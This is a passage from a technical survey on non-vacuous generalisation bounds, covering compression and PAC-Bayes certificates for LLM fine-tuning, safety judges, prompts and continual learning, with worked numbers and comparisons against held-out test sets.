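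With 20 training tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget, the gap for the largest character model was 0.26 nats. By the formula, a gap this small requires a code of less than half a bit per weight. The previous best bounds for models trained at this ratio came from 4-bit quantisation. Even if quantisation caused no errors, 4 bits per weight would give a gap of at least 1.16 nats here. The new bounds also beat this error-free quantisation on FineWeb and the images.

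The bound improved with model size even with the same amount of data, whereas a bound based on the VC dimension would have got worse. Larger models learned more from each token, so reaching a given loss took fewer bits. When a model saw the same 100 million tokens repeatedly, the code grew. Training loss kept falling, but after about one pass through the data the growth of the code outweighed the drop in loss. At 20 tokens per weight, the number of bits per weight fell as a power of model size. If this trend continued indefinitely, the gap would vanish, but that is an extrapolation from models of up to a billion weights.

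Qiu and colleagues calculated the lengths of these codes without producing the files, which is enough because the bound only requires that such a code exists. Producing the files would be impractical for a whole batch, since the number of attempts needed to find a suitable candidate grows exponentially with the divergence. They instead drew the text directly from the teacher, which gives a student with the same distribution, and the calculation then takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. Actual lengths vary around the calculated average, by an estimated 1% or less for a model with 100 million weights.

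### Paying only for the change

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so the decoder can contain that model and the file only has to describe the change. Pretraining and fine-tuning are then two tasks in sequence, and the result of the first serves as the prior for the second. A model with four billion weights at 4 bits each takes 16 billion bits, but the change can take a few thousand bits.

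In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) apply this to training in which a program checks a language model's answers and the model becomes more likely to give answers that pass. Their base model, Qwen3.5-4B, has about four billion weights. They first train a teacher with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The teacher's change would still take far too many bits to encode, so they train a student to imitate it using TinyLoRA, which adjusts only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network. They then round these 3,984 numbers to five levels and compress the result.

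The proof has to handle randomness in the model's answers, because a language model normally draws each token at random from probabilities that depend on its weights. Zhu and colleagues instead draw random noise first, independently of the model, and add it to the model's scores. Choosing the token with the highest total gives the same distribution. Once the noise is fixed, the answer depends only on the prompt and the model, so Hoeffding's inequality and the weighted union bound apply.

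For mathematics, the file has 7,726 bits and the training set has 456,285 prompts. Describing the student costs $7{,}726\ln2\approx5{,}355$, and recording the file's length and allowing for $\delta=0.05$ bring the total to 5,377. Dividing by twice the number of prompts and taking the square root gives 0.077. Zhu and colleagues use 64 answers per prompt to estimate the accuracy, which raises this to 0.086. They also measured accuracy on only 4,096 of the training prompts, which adds another 0.022. The certified accuracy is therefore 10.9 percentage points below the measured accuracy. The same calculation for all four domains gives:

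| Domain | Training prompts | Bits | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

In every domain, the certified accuracy was between 9 and 51 points higher than the base model's measured accuracy. This is good evidence that the students learned something that carries over to new prompts from the same source. Imitating a teacher also mattered, since the bounds were on average 15% lower when Zhu and colleagues trained the tiny adapter directly with rewards.

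The compression bound is a weaker practical guarantee than an ordinary test, though. If the engineer kept 4,096 of the mathematics prompts out of training and sampled 64 answers to each, the gap would be 2.4 points. That test would use less than 1% of the data, and the engineer could apply it to the more accurate teacher. The compression bound helps more to explain why fine-tuning generalises, since it shows that a few thousand bits of change can account for most of the improvement.

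Both kinds of guarantee fail if the pretraining data contained the sample, because the pretrained model then depends on the sample, like the lookup table that broke the PAC-Bayes bound. The guarantees can still hold if the base model learned from other questions of the same kind, as long as it didn't learn from the ones that the bound counts as new evidence. Some of the general-knowledge questions come from collections that had been public for years before Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026, so its pretraining data may have included them.

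### Judges and prompts

Companies increasingly use language models as judges that decide whether another model's answer is safe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned five such judges on four labelled datasets. Their most compact adapter, LoRA-GT, trains as little as one number per layer. For a judge with 32 layers, storing these numbers at 2 bits each takes 64 bits. Earlier versions also stored a 16-bit scale for every layer, for a total of 576 bits. LoRA-GT stores one scale for the whole network, for a total of 80 bits, plus a few more for settings such as the random seed.

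They also use a fast-rate bound, which is tighter when the training error is low. For the largest Qwen3Guard model, with 8 billion weights, the results at 95% confidence were:

| Data | Examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Bound, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
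| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

The bound for BeaverTails is less than one point above the test error. Ordinary LoRA made fewer errors on all four data sets, but its files took up hundreds of thousands of bits or more, and all its bounds were vacuous. An engineer who chose a judge by its bound would accept about 60% more errors on Egida than with ordinary LoRA.

Lamb and colleagues argue that their method suits small data sets because it doesn't require holding any examples back. But even on Egida, 200 held-out examples would give a gap of 8.7 points. If the ordinary LoRA judge still had an error of about 10% after training on the other 592, its bound would be below 20%. Unlike held-out tests, the compression bounds show how an adapter's complexity affects generalisation. File length predicted the tightness of the bound much better than the judge's size did.

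The engineer can also leave the weights alone and change only the prompt. The prior is then the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for prompts that make Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech, using the bound as the search objective. When they told the prior's language model what the task was, the search settled on "Is this hate speech?", which takes only about 25 bits to encode under the prior. With 150 to 300 examples and 90% confidence, the bound on the error was 46.8%, compared with a test error of 11.2%.

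Searching for accuracy alone produced a long prompt listing religion, ethnicity and other characteristics. The prompt took about 120 bits to encode, and its bound was 163%. Its test error was 14.1%, but the confidence intervals of all the prompts overlap, so this is weak evidence that a shorter prompt works better. In 2023, Akinwande and colleagues obtained much tighter bounds for prompts, often within a few points of the test error, but they had far more data. A prompt that someone wrote before seeing any examples doesn't need a prior. With 150 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a gap of 8.8 points at the same confidence.

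### The certified model and the model in use

A certificate covers only the exact model that the code describes. Zhu and colleagues certify the student after rounding, not the teacher. Their students kept between 84% and 97% of the teachers' accuracy, so a company that deployed the teacher would get higher accuracy but no guarantee. The requential code also describes only the student. Bounds from direct optimisation, like most PAC-Bayes bounds, cover a randomised network rather than a fixed one.

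The simplest remedy is to deploy the certified version, as Lamb and colleagues intend for their judges. Otherwise the engineer can measure how often the two versions disagree, which requires no labels. If a classifier and its compressed version give different answers on at most 3% of new photographs, their error rates differ by at most 3 percentage points. If they disagree on 3% of a sample of 10,000 fresh photographs from the same site, the true disagreement rate is at most 4.2%, with 95% confidence.

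Another option is to limit how much information training can take from the data. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model by trying random changes and recording only whether each new version does better than an earlier one on the training set. If each comparison has two possible outcomes, $b$ comparisons yield at most $b$ bits and can lead to at most $2^b$ final models for a given random seed. A union bound over these models applies to the final model itself, with its weights at full precision.

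For 150 comparisons on 7,473 school mathematics problems, the bound on the gap is 8.5 points at 95% confidence. The method raised the test accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 80.0% to 82.9%, averaged over five runs. The bound therefore limits overfitting but is too loose to certify a 2.9-point improvement. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the gain from the same number of comparisons was only 0.3 points before instruction training and 0.5 points after it.

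### Abilities from pretraining

All these fine-tuning certificates bound $R_2$, the risk on the new task, and none bounds $R_1$, the risk on what the model could do before. For example, a model fine-tuned on mathematics could solve mathematics problems perfectly and answer every other question with a number. Its certificate would be the same as if it had kept its other abilities, because the sample contains only mathematics problems.

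A short description does not prevent forgetting, because the number of bits measures how many alternatives the code has to distinguish, and one bit is enough to choose between two very different models. A PAC-Bayes bound on forgetting would also need the disagreement term, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's model rarely has the original training data needed to estimate it.

The engineer can test particular abilities after fine-tuning. If the labelled test examples played no part in fine-tuning, the bound needs no term for the length of the code. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four specialised students on the other three domains. The certified accuracy was higher than the base model's accuracy in nine of the twelve cases. The worst result was for the student trained on database queries, whose certified accuracy in mathematics was 4 points below the base model's accuracy.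 Part of that gap comes from the bound, since a certified accuracy is always somewhat lower than the measured one.

Labiad and colleagues also measured other abilities before and after fine-tuning. In their five-run experiments, scores on a test of everyday reasoning changed by less than 0.1 points. In a separate run with 300 comparisons, the Llama model gained 7.1 points on the problems it was trained for but lost 0.9 points on a simpler set of arithmetic questions.

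Such tests don't need much data. With 4,096 labelled prompts per ability and 64 answers to each, the gap is 2.4 points for one ability and only 3.2 points if the guarantee has to hold for 20 abilities at once. Deciding what to test is harder, because nobody has a complete list of what a model learned in pretraining.

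## Bounds computed for networks trained on task sequences

The certificates for fine-tuning cover only the newest task. Researchers have also computed bounds for networks that learned dozens of tasks in a row, including bounds for the earliest tasks.

### Old-task loss over 80 and 100 tasks

Friedman and Meir tested their old-task bound on 100 synthetic tasks with ten-dimensional inputs, under three kinds of shift between tasks. When all the tasks were similar, the average loss on old tasks was 3.2% and the bound was 5.3%. When later tasks were orthogonal to earlier ones, the loss was 10.2% and the bound was 12.0%.

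These bounds are much tighter than the 58% in the forest and marsh example. No other term in the bound is negative, so the disagreement term was at most 5.3 points in the first case and 12.0 in the second. Rare classifiers that fail badly on old tasks therefore had little effect on the estimate. Nobody can average over all the networks that a prior allows, so this is still an estimate from a finite number of draws, which can miss the rare ones.

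Friedman and Meir used test data from the old tasks to evaluate the bound. This is a reasonable way to check how tight the bound is, but a learner that had discarded its old data could not have computed either bound.

An engineer who has old test data can also measure the old-task loss directly. If the final network has a loss of 3.2% on 594 old test examples, six from each of 99 old tasks, then with 95% confidence its average risk on those tasks is at most 5.3%. For the orthogonal shift, 19 examples per old task are enough to match the 12.0%. These calculations use the fast-rate form of the test-set bound, which needs no prior, divergence or disagreement term.

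Measured forgetting was negative: the networks did better on old tasks at the end than just after learning them. A network trained on only one sample still makes errors that more data would remove, and later tasks can supply that data if they depend on the same features. If the loss just after learning had averaged 5%, for example, a final loss of 3.2% would mean forgetting of $-1.8$ points, while the bound of 5.3% would show only that forgetting was at most 0.3 points. Sequences with negative forgetting are an easy test for a forgetting bound, since they don't show how tight it is when a network loses most of what it knew.

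Friedman and Meir also used 80 tasks made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In permuted MNIST, each task rearranges the pixels in its own fixed way, while in split MNIST, each task covers only some of the digits. The 2024 version compared the method only with maximum-likelihood training, which fits each new sample without penalising movement away from the old posterior. That comparison can show what the penalty adds, but not whether the method is better than replay or other established ways to reduce forgetting. The abstract of the published version reports tight bounds for several problems and algorithms.

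### Cumulative loss over 120 tasks

For their bound on cumulative loss, Friedman and Meir trained convolutional networks on 120 tasks made from MNIST or CIFAR-10. One training method was *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The other was *variational inference*, which trains a distribution over weights and penalises its divergence from the previous one. A PaperNotes summary of Friedman and Meir's paper gives these results, averaged over five random seeds:

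| Method | Tasks | Average error | Error at task 120 | Bound on average error | Bound at task 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Permuted MNIST | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| EWC | Split MNIST | 0.9% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| EWC | Split CIFAR-10 | 34.4% | 34.7% | 47.9% | 39.7% |
| Variational inference | Permuted MNIST | 15.5% | 4.7% | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Variational inference | Split MNIST | 17.6% | 5.1% | 19.4% | 7.5% |
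| Variational inference | Split CIFAR-10 | 49.8% | 49.5% | 52.2% | 52.5% |

The bounds for variational inference were tight, about two points above the actual error, because its training objective is essentially the bound itself. For EWC the gap ranged from 3 to 14 points, but EWC learned so much better that its bound was lower than the actual error of variational inference on all three sets of tasks. The method with the lowest bound has the best guarantee, even if another method's bound is tighter.

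The theorem may also explain why variational inference learned slowly. The bound divides the average divergence by $\sqrt T$, so with 120 tasks an average divergence of 1 adds 9 points. A gap of 2.4 points therefore allows an average divergence of at most about 0.26 per task. For Gaussians of equal width, that means moving the centre by only 0.7 standard deviations, measured over all the network's weights together.

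The only bound the summary counts as vacuous is the 52.2% error bound for variational inference on split CIFAR-10. It is below 100%, but guessing between two equally common classes would give an error of 50%. The network's real error was 49.8%, so the bound was accurate and the learner had failed, doing barely better than guessing.

On tasks made from ImageNet, the bounds were far below the roughly 98% error of a random model:

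| Method | Average error | Bound | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 33.5% | 40.1% | 5.7 points |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 34.8% | 41.4% | 7.8 points |
| Replay | 55.7% | 62.5% | 2.8 points |

The gap between bound and error was nearly the same for all three methods, so the bounds rank them in the same order as their errors. Replay forgot the least but had by far the highest average error. Adding forgetting to the average error gives a final error over all tasks of roughly 39% for EWC, 42% for gradient descent and 58% for replay. EWC had both the best bound on cumulative loss and the lowest final error in this experiment, but the theorem does not guarantee that the two coincide, because it does not cover performance on old tasks.

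The abstract of the 2026 paper calls its bounds on several vision problems non-vacuous, which is an achievement for a theorem that covers any learning algorithm. A small test set would still give tighter bounds. With 30 held-out examples per task, 3,600 in total, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between measured and true average error to 2.0 points at 95% confidence, whatever the training method. For EWC on permuted MNIST, an error of 1.0% on those examples would give a bound of 1.5% with the fast-rate form, compared with the paper's 10.6%.

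### A certificate for each task

A bound on the average risk across tasks can be low even if the network fails on one of them. Comeau and colleagues instead bound the final network's risk on every task at once, using *sample compression*. If a small subset of the training examples is enough to rebuild a network exactly, the rest can serve as a test set. The bound has to account for the choice of subset, since the learner saw all the examples before choosing.

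CoP2L selects training images in rounds. In each round, it computes the loss on all available training images, adds those with the highest losses to the selection, and trains the network on the selected images. It repeats this until all unselected images have a low loss, then goes back to the round with the best bound for the current task. A random sample of the unselected images goes into a replay buffer. If a later task worsens the network's performance on these images, they can join the selection, and the network trains on them.

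If the selection contains $s$ of a task's $n$ images, the theorem has the form

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\,\|\,R)\le\frac{1}{n-s}\Big[\ln\binom ns+\ln\frac T\delta+c\Big],$$

where $\hat R$ is the error on the unselected images and $T$ is the number of tasks. The cost $c$ covers the other information needed to rebuild the network, such as the number of training rounds for every task and when a selected image left the buffer. The proof fixes the samples from all the other tasks and treats only this task's sample as random. It then divides the failure probability among the $T$ tasks.

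Suppose there are 20 tasks with 2,500 images each, and each task takes ten rounds that each select four images. If later tasks select no more of a task's images and the network makes no errors on the other 2,460, the bound for that task is 12% at 95% confidence. The logarithm of the number of possible selections contributes 202 to the bracket, and the record of rounds contributes 106. With 40 tasks, the record's contribution doubles and the bound rises to 16%, even if the network has forgotten nothing. For a fixed number of images per task, every such bound becomes vacuous once the sequence is long enough.

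Comeau and colleagues report non-vacuous bounds for CIFAR-10 split into five tasks and CIFAR-100 split into 20, with a buffer of 2,000 images. The bounds followed the trends in test error and were tighter on CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images per class. They were also tighter when the network was given each image's task, but there was little forgetting to prevent in that setting. On 20 tasks with a vision transformer, ordinary fine-tuning reached 97.6% accuracy and CoP2L reached 97.2%.

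When the network was not given the task identity, accuracy fell to 8.5% with fine-tuning but reached 70.6% with CoP2L, 69.2% with plain replay and 77.0% with DER, a stronger replay method. On CIFAR-10, CoP2L and the two replay methods were within about one point of each other in accuracy. The baselines are sensible, and the comparison shows that a learner can have a certificate for each task without losing much accuracy.

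The transformer was pretrained on ImageNet, and the experiments trained only a small network on top of its features. This is valid for CIFAR because the pretraining did not use the CIFAR sample. Comeau and colleagues also plot bounds for subsets of ImageNet, but note that these break the independence assumption. The features may depend on the same images used to compute the bound.

The buffer is enough for training but not for the certificate. To compute $\hat R$ for the first task after the twentieth, the engineer must run the final network on all the unselected images of the first task, so the group would have to keep its old photographs. If it kept just 250 images per task that had played no part in training, and the final network made no errors on them, the test-set bound for all 20 tasks would be 2.4%. Holding out these images would remove a tenth of the training data. That might matter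 for the smallest tasks, although the network in the example trains on only 40 images per task anyway.

### Joint training on many tasks

Certificates can also improve when tasks share most of what the network has to learn. Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, train on all the tasks at the same time and give each task $j$ its own network, with weights

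$$\theta_j=\theta_0+Q\alpha_j.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is a random starting point, $Q$ is a matrix of $k$ directions that all the tasks share, and $\alpha_j$ contains $k$ numbers for task $j$. Each shared direction is a fixed random matrix multiplied by a vector of $l$ learned numbers. For $n$ tasks, training therefore adjusts $lk+nk$ numbers, however many weights the network has.

One test used 30 tasks made of MNIST digits with shuffled pixels, and a network with 21,840 weights. Ten shared directions with 65 learned numbers each were enough to reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary networks. Adding ten numbers for each task brings the total to 950, or about 32 per task. Tasks trained separately in random subspaces needed 400 numbers each.

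This is the compression bound for fine-tuning, except that the denominator counts the examples from all tasks and a single file describes all the networks. Encoding the tasks jointly makes this file shorter. For 60 tasks based on US census data (Folktables), the task-specific numbers took 1,124 bits when encoded jointly and 2,591 bits when encoded one task at a time. With 900 examples per task, these bits alone would give a gap of 8.5 points with joint encoding and 12.9 points with separate encoding.

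Zakerinia and colleagues report the following bounds on test error. The joint bounds use a fast-rate theorem, and the last column is for a new task that reuses the shared directions:

| Tasks | Numbers per task, separate | Numbers per task, joint | Bound, separate | Bound, joint | Bound, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | 400 | 32 | 61.2% | 19.6% | 15.1% |
| MNIST, permuted labels | 300 | 167 | 57.6% | 35.0% | 49.7% |
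| Folktables | 50 | 10 | 56.6% | 38.8% | 40.1% |
| Products (text data) | 50 | 10 | 33.2% | 20.3% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10 subsets, transformer | 200 | 27 | 66.0% | 28.0% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-100 subsets, transformer | 550 | 100 | 90.5% | 65.8% | 60.6% |

Joint training improves the bound substantially in every row, which is good evidence that sharing accounts for part of the generalisation. The improvement is much smaller for permuted labels, which makes sense because the 30 tasks needed 50 shared directions, more than one per task. On Folktables, which has two classes, the separate bound was above the 50% error expected from guessing on balanced labels, while the joint bound was below it.

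These bounds are still weak guarantees. The 85% accuracy target on shuffled pixels was 90% of the full-size networks' average accuracy, so that average must have been about 94%. If the engineer held out 100 of the 2,000 examples from each task, the gap between measured and true error, averaged over all 30 tasks, would be 2.2 points. Assuming the slightly smaller training sets made little difference, the full-size networks would get an error bound of about 8%, compared with 19.6% for the compressed ones.

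Joint training also avoids the main difficulty of a sequence, because all the samples are available throughout and each task has its own $\alpha_j$. In a sequence, if the shared directions change when task 31 arrives, all 30 earlier networks change too, and the engineer needs the old samples to check them. The last column of the table is closer to continual learning, since $Q$ stays fixed and the new task adds only its own numbers, including some for extra random directions. The old networks don't change, so nothing is forgotten, but they also gain nothing from the new task. The group must also know which site each photograph comes from.

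### Theorems that justify a penalty

Many training methods for continual learning are presented with a generalisation theorem but without a computed value of the bound for the trained network. The theorem contains a term such as the distance between the old and new weights, the method penalises that term, and an experiment shows that forgetting falls. The experiment tests whether the penalty helps, but it doesn't establish that the bound explains the result, because a penalty can be useful even if the bound it comes from is vacuous at every setting.

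*Dynamic Feedback Engines* (2025) controls the layers of a network separately during continual learning. It includes a PAC-Bayes theorem with an added entropy term and a second theorem that bounds forgetting by how far the parameters drift. The PAC-Bayes theorem uses a true expectation where a computable bound would need a sample average. According to the proof, replacing the expectation with a sample average would add a term that vanishes as the sample size grows. A simplified version collects several other terms into an unspecified constant. In this form, the theorem gives no number to compare with the measured error.

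The simplified version also replaces the divergence's measure of distance with a cruder one, the squared distance between the weights multiplied by $\kappa$, the largest eigenvalue of the inverse of the prior's covariance matrix. If the prior's standard deviations range from 0.01 to 1, $\kappa$ is 10,000. A move of length 1 in the widest direction is then one standard deviation, but the simplified bound treats it as 100. The engineer may still find that penalising distance helps, but this bound is no guide to how strong the penalty should be.

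Flatness objectives have a similar problem. The old-task bound by Wang, Zhang and colleagues contains a flatness term, but its proof does not apply to the five small networks they trained, so their accuracy does not confirm the bound. Better accuracy could come from averaging the five networks' outputs, from flatter minima or from the way the system adjusted forgetting. Experiments would have to change one of these at a time to separate their effects.

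Friedman and Meir derived their algorithm from their forgetting bound and evaluated that bound. But a bound on the new task alone leads to the same penalty, so lower forgetting would not show that the forgetting bound had contributed anything to the choice of method.

A better test would compute the whole bound for several penalty strengths and several sequences, then check whether it predicts which network forgets least. The cumulative-loss results are a reason for caution, because EWC ended with both lower error and a lower bound than variational inference on all three sets of tasks, even though variational inference minimises the bound directly and EWC has no direct link to it.

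### Keeping a test set for old tasks

Even the tightest information bounds for replay depend on held-out data. To compute them, Wen and colleagues draw examples in pairs, train on one chosen at random from each pair and hold out the other for testing.

Suppose the network makes no errors on the training examples and is wrong on 6% of their partners. The losses identify the held-out example in those 6% of pairs and give no information in the rest, where they are equal. The information is therefore $0.06\ln2$ per pair. The fast-rate bound for zero training error divides this by $\ln2$, which gives 6% again. The bound is exact because the calculation already contains the test error. It is therefore useful for studying what drives generalisation, but an engineer who only wants the error rate can measure it directly on the held-out examples.

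A test set for old tasks can be small, but the number of examples needed grows with the number of tests. The six examples per task in the synthetic experiment are enough for one test of the final network. If the guarantee has to hold for 100 separate tests along the sequence, the failure probability for each is $0.05/100$, and matching the same bound takes about 15 examples per old task.

This calculation still assumes that the test results never influence training. If the engineer sees a poor score on the forest and retrains until it improves, the final network depends on the test photographs, and the bound no longer holds. Limiting the feedback helps, as it did for fine-tuning by comparisons. If each test returns only "pass" or "fail", 100 tests can lead to at most $2^{100}$ networks for a given set of training data and random seed. A union bound over these networks requires about 144 examples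 per old task, which is less than 2% of the camera group's 10,000 labelled photographs a week.
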